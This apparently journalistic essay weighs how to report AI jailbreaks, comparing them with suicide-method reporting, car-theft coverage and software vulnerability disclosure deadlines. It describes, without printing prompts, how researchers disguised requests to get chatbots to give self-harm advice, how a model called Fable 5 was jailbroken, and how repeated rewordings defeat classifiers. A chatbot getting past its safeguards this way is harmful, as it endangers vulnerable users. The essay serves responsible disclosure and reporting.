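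In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update, eventually intended for about 8.3 million vehicles in the United States. The institute later found that theft claims were 53% lower for cars with the update than for similar cars without it. Owners who update their cars may also park them more carefully, so the software may not account for the whole difference. But people in cities with many thefts had the most reason to get the update, which would make it look less effective than it was.

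The larger problem was that by the end of 2023, only about 30% of the eligible cars in the institute's data had received the update. If it cut thefts by 53% in those cars and did nothing for the rest, total thefts would have fallen by only about 16%. Hyundai said that 61% of its eligible cars had the update by August 2024, two years after the videos took off. Thieves who can't tell whether a car has the update may also still break a window to find out.

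Owners needed to know which models were vulnerable, that a free update existed and that a steering-wheel lock would help in the meantime. A news report could give them this information without explaining how the thieves started the engine, but many reports included the essential detail anyway. The videos had already made it easy to find, but a report could still have introduced it to people who had never looked for it.

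### What the codes allow

Ofcom, which regulates television and radio in the United Kingdom, forbids broadcasters from describing or demonstrating criminal techniques with "essential details" that could enable someone to commit a crime, unless this is editorially justified. The rule is in the same section of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code as the ban on material likely to encourage crime, but it applies even if the programme condemns the crime.

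Because the rule restricts only "essential details", a programme can still cover much of the subject. A consumer programme could name the vulnerable cars, interview owners and show a broken window, but would have to leave out the step that makes the theft possible or justify including it. The exception is broad, and the rule doesn't list what qualifies. A broadcaster might argue, for example, that a manufacturer had denied the problem and that only a demonstration would prove it. Ofcom normally judges such arguments after the broadcast, when viewers have already seen the technique.

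Ofcom's rule on suicide is somewhat stricter than its rule on criminal techniques. Broadcasters may include methods of suicide or self-harm only if both the editorial purpose and the context, such as the time of broadcast and the likely audience, justify it. The rule on criminal techniques does not mention context separately, perhaps because people can learn a technique from a programme whenever it airs.

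British newspapers work under different rules. The Editors' Code, which most of the large national papers follow, tells journalists reporting a suicide to avoid excessive detail about the method, while recognising the media's right to report legal proceedings. It has no similar clause about criminal techniques. A newspaper could therefore print the step that a broadcaster had to justify, unless printing it broke the law or the paper's own editor objected.

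## How far do those findings apply to jailbreaks?

The case for treating jailbreaks like suicide methods is an argument by analogy:

1. When the news describes a method of suicide, more people use that method.
2. A jailbreak is also a method.
3. So when the news describes a jailbreak, more people will use it.

An editor who wants to act on this also has to assume that more use means more harm.

The evidence supports the first premise reasonably well for new methods and for celebrities' deaths (the 30% rise), but it is less clear how much of the effect comes from the description itself.

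The second premise is only loosely true. A suicide method causes the death itself, but someone who uses a jailbreak gets only an answer and still has to act on it to cause harm. In the invented bank scam, someone who copies the Tamarisk prompt gets a convincing letter, but to steal money they also need a list of addresses, a fake website and an account that the police can't trace.

The conclusion is probably true even without support from suicide research. If a newspaper prints a prompt that makes a famous chatbot misbehave, some readers will try it, mostly out of curiosity. But every extra use of a suicide method puts someone's life in danger, whereas a jailbreak could become ten times as popular without hurting anybody. The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that more use means more harm, which suicide research can't establish for jailbreaks.

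### Where the two cases differ

Guidelines on reporting suicide are meant to protect people who may be in crisis when they read a story. Someone who wants to defraud pensioners usually had the idea before reading about a jailbreak, so an article is unlikely to supply the motive. It could supply a missing technique, though, as Surette's work on prisoners suggests. That makes dramatic coverage of jailbreaks less worrying than dramatic coverage of suicide, but it doesn't make printing the steps any safer.

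Part of the suicide effect also has little to do with information, because some people copy a celebrity they identify with even if they already knew the method. Readers don't identify with a prompt, and although a teenager may admire a well-known jailbreaker, imitating him means looking for more jailbreaks, not attacking someone. This part of the effect should be mostly absent from jailbreak stories, which makes them less dangerous in this respect.

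How much a story adds depends on what readers already know. Most suicide coverage mentions familiar methods, while a sophisticated jailbreak may be one that only a few experts could devise. The closest comparison is the new suicide method that spread after the 1998 news reports in Hong Kong. The usual suicide figures may therefore understate the effect of publishing a sophisticated jailbreak, though this doesn't apply to the many jailbreaks that are simple lies.

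A suicide method stays dangerous as long as people can get the means, whereas an article about a jailbreak becomes mostly harmless once the company has blocked the prompt. This difference favours publication for hosted models, provided someone has checked that the block works, but not for open-weight models.

The possible number of victims is a reason for more caution with jailbreaks. Most suicides involve one death, whereas a fraudster may have thousands of victims and a biological attack could kill far more people. Suppose that a published prompt created a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected toll would be ten deaths, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 there would be no attack, and a before-and-after study would find no effect. Suicide researchers can detect a 13% rise because suicides are common. Failing to find evidence of harm is much less reassuring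 when the possible harm is a rare disaster.

Finally, one reader with a short program can send the same jailbreak prompt thousands of times, or build it into a paid service whose customers never see it. The number of readers who copy a prompt is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. Repetition also makes a prompt easier for the company running the model to notice and block, but nobody is watching for it when the model runs on a private computer.

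### Do small obstacles stop people?

If a newspaper withholds a jailbreak, a determined reader may still find it elsewhere. Research on restricting access to means of suicide is relevant because it tests whether making suicide harder, but not impossible, prevents deaths. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of public places where many people had died. Most of the studies were about physical barriers, and the review compared deaths before and after the barriers were installed.

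| Deaths counted | Change after access was restricted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 91% fall | 79% to 96% fall |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 1% fall | 28% fall to 38% rise |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 19% rise | 10% fall to 58% rise |
| By the same method anywhere in the area studied | 23% fall | 8% to 35% fall |
| By any method | 3% fall | 17% fall to 14% rise |

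Deaths by the same method fell by 23%, which would not have happened if everyone had gone somewhere else. But the results don't rule out some movement to other places. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found a 44% rise at nearby sites, though the fall at the restricted sites more than offset it. The figure for all suicides is also hard to interpret. In Australia, only about 1% of suicides happen at such places, so preventing every one of them would barely change the national total.

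Obstacles can work because a suicidal crisis is often short. *Seeing the similarities*, a 2026 paper about harmful products, explains that "points of resistance" slow people down until the crisis passes, and that most people who survive self-harm do not later die by suicide.

A barrier is a fairly large obstacle, however. Britain's 1998 limit on how much of a common painkiller a shop could sell in one pack is a better test of a small obstacle, because anyone could get round it by visiting another shop. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a 2021 review, estimated that suicides by overdose of that drug were 40% lower in England and Wales afterwards (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). But *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a 2011 review, reports doubts that the limit was responsible, because deaths involving antidepressants fell similarly.

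The wider evidence suggests that stronger restrictions work better. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) brought together 20 earlier reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality. Five of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% after the painkiller limit, but the results for deaths were mixed. Bans on dangerous pesticides worked better than licences to buy them, and full-height barriers on railway platforms worked better than half-height ones.

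One problem with applying this research to jailbreaks is that the obstacle in an AI system is the safeguard, not the newspaper's silence. A refusal resembles the barrier in the research, and a published jailbreak shows people a gap in it. Means-restriction research is therefore better evidence for building good safeguards than for keeping quiet about bad ones, although a safeguard prevents more harm if fewer people know how to get past it.

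The other problem is that most serious misuse of AI isn't the product of a brief crisis. A fraudster who fails today can try again tomorrow or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. One of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied did that. Changing models takes a minute, and a criminal has no reason to care which one they use.

Small obstacles may still deter opportunists, not just people in a suicidal crisis. The software update for Kia and Hyundai cars was followed by far fewer thefts. But the update blocked the theft technique, so it too is better evidence for fixing flaws than for hiding them. Some AI misuse is probably impulsive as well, such as a teenager's attempt to make a humiliating picture of a classmate after an argument. A refusal might give that teenager time to calm down. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse is impulsive, so an editor can reasonably hope that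 withholding a prompt deters casual users but shouldn't expect it to stop a professional.

### When the jailbreak produces self-harm advice

These objections mostly don't apply when a chatbot gives self-harm advice after a user gets past its safeguards, because the person at risk is the same vulnerable reader whom suicide guidelines protect. A chatbot that refuses and offers a helpline number puts a small obstacle in front of someone at a moment when it could matter, and a story that explains how to get past the refusal helps remove that obstacle.

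Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University, made a similar point about delay. She and a colleague, Annika Schoene, found that several leading chatbots would discuss suicide methods in detail after a simple change to the request. The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), reprinted from the Los Angeles Times, reports that Canca suggested chatbots could impose a waiting period before giving such information, as some American states do for gun purchases.

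News coverage in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly told readers how users had got past these safeguards. The Los Angeles Times story did so, but only after the researchers had told the companies, which blocked the prompts the researchers had tested. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* also explained how the safeguards were bypassed. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) described how he had bypassed the safeguards, as did a New York Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

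The same thing happened after a British inquest in March 2026 into the death of another 16-year-old. The coroner described the bypass in court, and the Guardian quoted him. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a public tracker of AI incidents, included the bypass in a three-sentence summary. These examples are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of stories revealed the bypass. But they include national newspapers and an international body, so this was not just carelessness at a few small outlets.

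Most of these reports did not print a complete prompt, but the bypasses were so simple that a reader who knows the family of technique can write one immediately. Naming the family (level 3) therefore reveals the method (level 4), so a reporter who would normally stop at level 3 should stop at level 2.

The bypasses did not stop working quickly either. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published tests in which researchers posed as teenagers. Education Week (2025) told readers how the researchers had overcome ChatGPT's refusals. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* prints the exact phrase, which researchers used again on 16 September with a newer model.

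More than a year later, CCDH tested four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs received harmful answers at first. The researchers then disguised the requests that had failed, and the total rose to 82%, which implies that about seven in ten of the disguised requests succeeded. CCDH counted an answer as harmful even if it came with warnings, so the figures don't mean that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm in 82% of cases. They do suggest that simple disguises still worked, and Tech Times listed some of them.

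Reporters have a serious reason to discuss the bypass. Parents may assume that a refusal protects their children, and they need to know how easy it is to get past one. In the Californian case, the New York Times also reported that ChatGPT itself had given the boy the idea, which matters a great deal in judging OpenAI's responsibility. But a reporter could convey almost all of this without quoting the statement, by writing that the boy "got past the safeguards with a simple statement that the chatbot had suggested".

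Journalists can show the same restraint when reporting the chatbot's answers. Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*, an Associated Press story, said only that the chatbot had allegedly given the boy information about his "manner of death". Readers could understand the allegation just as well without a named method. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high-risk questions about suicide, new study finds* quoted a researcher who named a specific one.

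Existing guidance does not quite cover jailbreaks. The World Health Organization's advice against describing the method clearly applies to what a chatbot says, but less clearly to a bypass, which is a way of finding a method. In February, Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) expressed serious concerns about the safety of chatbots, but Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), published four months later, did not mention them. The guidelines do tell journalists to be wary of detail from inquests and not to link to websites that promote suicide. Advice against explaining how to make a chatbot discuss methods would be a small addition.

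No study shows that these stories led to any deaths. Many people could think of such a simple bypass on their own, or get the idea from the chatbot, so leaving it out may prevent little harm. But someone in a crisis may not think of it, and readers lose so little without it that it is worth leaving out. A story on this subject should also include a helpline, such as Samaritans (116 123) in Britain and Ireland or 988 in the United States and Canada.

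### What carries over

| How well it carries over | Finding or rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Leave out how a user got a chatbot to give self-harm advice | The readers at risk are the ones whom suicide guidelines already protect |
| Well | Take most care with techniques that few people know | Nobody can use a technique they have never heard of, whatever their motive |
| Weakly | Describing a method leads to more harm | More people will probably try a published jailbreak, but most of them won't hurt anyone |
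| Weakly | Small obstacles prevent harm | They may stop an impulsive user, but a fraudster can wait or change models |
| Not at all | The 13% and 30% rises after celebrity suicides | They measure deaths, partly among people who identified with a celebrity, and can't predict AI misuse |
| Not at all | A method stays usable after publication | A company can block a prompt on a hosted model, though not on copies of an open-weight one |

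## How does software security decide when to publish a flaw?

Guidelines on suicide and crime mostly tell journalists what to leave out, but security researchers have argued at least as much about when to publish, because a flaw that is dangerous today may be harmless once people have installed a fix. Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder immediately publishes all the details, whether or not a fix exists.

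### How deadlines came about

In the early years of computer networks, researchers usually reported flaws only in private. After 1988 they could send them to CERT/CC, which checked each report, alerted the company and published the details once a fix was available. The security expert Bruce Schneier recalled in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that this gave companies no reason to hurry, since nobody would publish anything until a fix was available. Some companies threatened the researchers instead, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

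In a later essay, Schneier pointed out that a flaw harms a company's customers much more than the company, which has to pay for the repair. The company can therefore save money by delaying the repair if nobody embarrasses it. Researchers tried announcing flaws without giving details, but companies called them "theoretical" and still didn't fix them.

Some researchers then began to publish everything. In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a flaw and discuss how to deal with it. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes how system administrators welcomed the detail after years of vague official advisories. Attackers could read the list too. Microsoft received the most criticism and at first disputed or ignored much of it. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired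 some of the hackers who had been criticizing its security record.

Supporters of full disclosure also doubted that secrecy protected anyone. An article published by the computing association USENIX (1999) argued that the person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and that attackers may have known about it for months or years. If so, silence mainly keeps the information from the people who need to defend themselves. But the article relied on experience and gave no estimate of how often two people find the same flaw.

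Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gave the company a head start but did not let it extend the secrecy indefinitely by doing nothing. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced to Bugtraq's readers that CERT/CC would start publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix. Schneier approved of the head start, but he thought it worked only because companies knew that the researcher could publish everything anyway.

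### From report to technical details

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an email program that lets strangers read users' messages, and reports it to the company on 1 March. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, companies commonly promise to acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours. If this company doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several companies, she can ask CERT/CC to help.

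CERT/CC first tries to verify the report. It may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or because its staff are too busy. If it accepts the report, it contacts the company and plans an embargo, which typically lasts 45 days from the first attempt at contact. If CERT/CC first tried to reach the company on 1 March, a 45-day embargo would end on 15 April.

The company uses this time to write and test a fix. Other companies may have built the same faulty code into their products, so CERT/CC warns them privately and, where possible, gets them the fix before the flaw becomes public. The flaw also gets a CVE number, a standard reference that lets everyone check they are discussing the same flaw. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows the company and the researcher a draft of its advisory.

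CERT/CC publishes the advisory on the agreed day, explaining the problem and how to install the fix or otherwise reduce the risk. The company and the researcher usually publish their own advisories. If the company has never replied, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The researcher is free to publish at any time, because CERT/CC regards her as the owner of the information.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC asks companies for statements and posts them even when they contradict its own assessment, so a reporter can often find both sides of a dispute on one page.

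Full technical details may come even later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will generally publish full details 30 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install the fix. If the email company released its fix on 20 March, the details would follow around 19 April.

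### How long is the deadline?

Two of the best-known deadlines changed in November 2026. On 13 November, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced new rules for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Three days later, Anthropic also cut its deadlines, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Who reports the flaw | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using it | Wait between a fix and full details |
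|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | No fixed period |
| Project Zero, until 13 November 2026 | 90 days | Separate rules | 30 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | Separate Google policy | None |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | 30 days |

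CERT/CC has used a 45-day deadline since 2000. It calls this tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also advises researchers and companies to treat any published deadline as the start of a negotiation. Anthropic may give 14 more days to a company that is making progress, and will agree a separate timetable for flaws that are especially hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

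Project Zero, by contrast, is moving toward publishing flaws on a set day whether or not companies have fixed them, with a few exceptions such as some hardware flaws. It used to discuss with companies whether a flaw counted as fixed and whether they deserved extra time, but it now reports too many flaws to do this for each one. It still tracks fixes, but a reporter can't assume that users are safe once the deadline has passed.

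### Advisories and working code

An advisory tells people which product has a flaw, how serious it is and what they can do about it. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. There may be a technical explanation between the two, or a small program (a "proof of concept") that demonstrates the flaw without doing much damage. On the scale of detail for jailbreaks, an advisory is usually about level 2 or 3, a full technical explanation is level 4 and an exploit is level 5.

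CERT/CC drew this distinction when it introduced its deadline, promising to publish information about more flaws than before but adding, "We will not distribute exploits" (CERT/CC, 2000). In its experience, few people benefited from having exploits, and far more were harmed when others misused them.

Schneier explained that code is much more dangerous than a description because an attacker needs skill to turn a description into an attack. Once somebody has written an easy tool, people who don't understand the flaw can use it, and extra copies are free. The same is true of a working jailbreak prompt, which may also stay useful for longer because a company may never completely fix the weakness behind it.

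Still, he thought that researchers sometimes had to publish demonstration code. Companies could dismiss a vague warning as false and a scientific explanation as theoretical, and outsiders needed the code to check that a fix worked. He objected to ready-made attack tools, though he admitted that they were hard to distinguish from demonstration code. For example, a program that finds weak passwords helps administrators replace them, but it also helps thieves break in.

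These are good reasons for researchers to share code with one another, and perhaps to publish it, but poor reasons for a newspaper to print it. Readers of a story about the email flaw, like the Kia and Hyundai owners, need to know which versions are affected, whether a fix exists and how to install it. If the company denies the flaw, an independent specialist can run the code to check, as with a disputed jailbreak.

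### Does publication speed up fixes?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the main argument for publishing by studying how long companies took to fix flaws in the early 2000s. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This supports the researchers who had lost patience with private reports.

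The raw figures appear to show the opposite. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted flaws from 2001 to 2003 that the team had taken from a US government database. Flaws that researchers made public stayed unfixed longer than those they reported only to the company.

One possible explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of flaw. If researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately, and companies repaired those first, private reports would look more effective even if publicity also helped. The team's estimate accounted for severity, so it is probably the better guide. But nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, and companies' habits have changed a lot since 2003.

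Kenna Security (2020) and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used. They concluded that releasing an exploit before a fix existed did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. Kenna sold software for managing flaws, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the result suggests that a researcher who wants a faster fix may gain little by publishing working exploit code as well as disclosing the flaw.

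### Does it lead to more attacks?

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) is the largest study of this question. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws they had first reported to a company or coordinator.

After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. But they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. The two researchers suggested on LSE's business blog that full disclosure also led defenders to act sooner, so attackers gave up on the flaw and moved to another. They did not conclude that limited disclosure was always better.

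The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. An early attack is more likely to reach a firm that doesn't yet have a fix, and a thousand blocked attempts may do less damage than one that succeeds. The alerts measure attempts much better than losses. Researchers may also have chosen full disclosure for flaws that attackers would have favored anyway.

Full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many other flaws, a finding that is more worrying now than it was in 2015. The researchers suspected that attackers took advantage of these busy periods, when defenders had too much to do.

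A fix can also attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a company fixed a flaw that had not been public, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the company repaired. But fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

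The evidence is weaker on whether published code causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Researchers running decoy computers saw attempts against one network security product within six days of the release of demonstration code, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*. The timing is consistent with attackers using the code. But researchers tend to write demonstrations for important flaws, which attackers also want, so the timing alone can't show how many attacks the code added. Kenna's 473 cases can't settle the question either, because they include only flaws that attackers had used.

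### What AI changed in 2026

All these studies date from before AI models could find and exploit flaws at scale. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have access to capable models too, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw while its finder keeps it secret. Anthropic reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common. The 1999 argument against secrecy is therefore much stronger now.

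This affects the deadline. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding the same flaw on each day of an embargo. The total chance is about 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30, so a shorter embargo makes only a small difference. If the daily chance is 1%, the totals are 60% and 26%. A 90-day embargo can therefore be reasonable in one period and reckless in another, depending on the daily chance. The rates used here are invented, and nobody seems to have published a reliable real one.

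A shorter embargo helps only if the company can finish the fix in time. If it can't, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, including the many who would not have found it. The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports raised this objection when Project Zero consulted them. They also said that they might have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that a company that saw no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

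Repairs already seem to be falling behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. Some of the reports may have been recent, and Anthropic may not know about every fix, so maintainers haven't necessarily ignored the other 88%. According to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, MITRE, which runs the CVE system, has admitted that it can't keep up with the number of reports, and Linus Torvalds has said the same about Linux, the operating system he created.

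Users also have less time to install a fix once it exists. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that AI models are very effective at spotting known flaws in unpatched systems. Silvanovich thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can turn a fix into an exploit instantly.

Project Zero and Anthropic draw different conclusions from this. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait after a fix because it believes the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has kept a wait but shortened it. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers with good AI tools. Anthropic's choice makes more sense if some attackers still depend on finished explanations, and it does users little harm as long as they already know they need to install the fix.

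Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Anthropic gives companies less time for serious flaws because those could do the most harm if an attacker found them. Silvanovich argues, in effect, that severity doesn't change how likely an attacker is to find a flaw, so Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. A single deadline is also easier to automate, and Project Zero reports only fairly serious flaws. Anthropic reports a wider range, so it has more reason to set different deadlines.

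Anthropic's change gives maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, two thirds less time to fix a serious flaw. The company says it will suggest a fix where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. But Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that some serious flaws have passed the old 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing them. The company has given their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts little pressure on maintainers if the finder doesn't enforce it, and shortening it doesn't give volunteers more time to write a fix.

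Melissa Hathaway, who led a White House review of cybersecurity in 2009, argues that governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency teams now need to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces the summary of her article "Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI". She blames decades in which companies rushed products to market and left flaws for later, and calls for sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically. Such investment would address the shortage of repairs more directly than a new deadline, but would take far longer to arrange.

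One of Schneier's readers was less alarmed and argued that AI was mostly finding familiar kinds of mistake that companies should have fixed long ago. On this view, the flood will shrink once they clear the backlog. That could be true, but it doesn't help the people who have to deal with the backlog now.

### Who may hear before the public?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The project also meant that a few companies could learn about flaws in products that thousands of others used.

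According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the participants at first had to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed. For example, a large bank that found a flaw in a program might not have been free to warn a small credit union that used the same program.

Anthropic disputed part of this account. A spokesperson told Reuters that Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, and that participants themselves had asked for the confidentiality terms in their contracts. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that some participants had worried about attackers singling them out. That concern is legitimate, since a company that admits to finding a flaw may reveal that its own systems have it, but it is a much stronger reason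 to hide the company's name than to hide the flaw from other users.

In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms. Participants may now share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Quartz (2026) links the change to pressure from lawmakers and others. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic on 18 May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. But Anthropic had started telling participants about the new terms the week before, so his letter can't have prompted the change.

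The new terms permit sharing but don't require it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says critics' larger complaint is that a few dozen organisations can use the model while everyone else depends on what those organisations choose to pass on. The new terms don't change that. The usual disclosure rules still apply to anything participants share, so one who tells a reporter about an unfixed flaw will probably ask for an embargo. Before agreeing, the reporter should find out when the company received the report and the planned publication date.

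## Which security rules fit a flaw that may never be fully fixed?

A disclosure deadline works best when everyone can agree that a flaw exists, one company is responsible for it, that company can fix it, and the fix reaches users. The flaw in the email program met all four conditions. Jailbreaks usually fail at least one, so several organisations have begun writing separate rules for them.

### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

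Programmers can usually settle whether a bug exists, such as one that lets strangers read a user's messages. But an AI model's answers vary, and people expect it to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a report about a model often has to meet a statistical standard, although some answers are bad enough to count as flaws even if they happen only once.

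Suppose Tamarisk's maker updates the chatbot, and the bank-scam prompt that used to work in 31 of 50 tries now works in three. The company could fairly call that a fix, but the tester would also be right to say the jailbreak still works. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they're using, so the tester may also struggle to prove later that the original result was real.

Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the same prompt can work on models that different companies built separately. With ordinary software, one fix can often serve every company that used the same faulty code, but nothing Tamarisk's maker changes will protect Osier. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure rules, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If Tamarisk's maker blocks the prompt within a week and the tester then publishes it, Osier's maker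 may have had no time to block it.

A complete fix may not exist. *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that repairs to machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem and make the system more expensive or less useful. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, and some will always get through.

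The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining gaps are to find, which matters more in practice. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one set of defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method. The institute later jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer automated tasks. "Never fully fixed" can therefore describe a model that anyone can fool with a simple lie or one that only a specialist team can jailbreak.

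On the last condition, getting the fix to users, hosted models do better than ordinary software and open-weight models do worse.

### How much can a quick block achieve?

Supporters of deadlines can reply that a company doesn't need a perfect model to stop one technique. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. On 30 June, it announced the model's return with the new classifier. According to Resilient Cyber, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, independently verified that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The whole episode took less than half of CERT/CC's usual 45 days.

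Anthropic was under unusual pressure, with its newest model offline, so other repairs may take longer. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think quick repairs are generally possible, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They report that Google takes the opposite view and says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The two positions are partly compatible, because a company may be able to block a known technique in days and still need years to make its models much harder to jailbreak.

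A persistent user may still get past a very good block. If each reworded version of a prompt had a 1% chance of success, someone who sent 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This is a pessimistic estimate, because Anthropic's block works more than 99% of the time and similar prompts tend to fail together. Sending a hundred suspicious requests could also get the user noticed. Anthropic has described running more powerful classifiers on finished conversations to identify likely jailbreaks, which could catch some attempts that a faster check missed.

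A disclosure deadline still makes sense for a hosted model because it gives the company time to block the technique, warn other companies and test the block. After the deadline, journalists can report that the company has blocked the technique, if someone has checked, but not that it has fixed the underlying weakness.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a broader objection to borrowing rules from software security in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), before most people had heard of jailbreaks. They observed that AI researchers had imported conclusions from the debate over software flaws, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that nobody can assume the same is true of AI research, because it depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people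 outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge independently.

Both factors are useful for judging jailbreaks. Tamarisk's maker can adequately defend it, at least against the reported prompt, but nobody else can, and the maker can receive the prompt privately. Publishing the prompt would help mainly by pushing a slow company to act and by letting outsiders check its claims. Public information is more useful for flaws in ordinary software, because thousands of customers may have to protect their own machines.

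Osier is closer to ordinary software in this respect. A business that runs the model can add its own classifier, and it needs to know that the built-in safeguards are weak. CSET similarly recommends that people who disclose flaws in machine-learning systems do more to inform users, because the maker may be unable or unwilling to fix the system. But someone who downloads Osier to write scams won't add a classifier, so the copy used for harm will stay unprotected.

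Whether others find a jailbreak independently depends more on how simple it is than on the model. But Osier is somewhat easier to attack without help, since an attacker can run thousands of tests on a private computer unnoticed. The table summarizes these points.

| Question | Tamarisk (hosted) | Osier (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Is an adequate defence possible? | Yes, against the reported prompt, once its maker acts | Only for people who choose to add one |
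| Would attackers find the technique anyway? | Likely if it is simple, unlikely if it takes expert work | Somewhat more likely, because nobody can watch their tests |
| Who gains from a public warning? | Users who are choosing a chatbot | Businesses that run the model |
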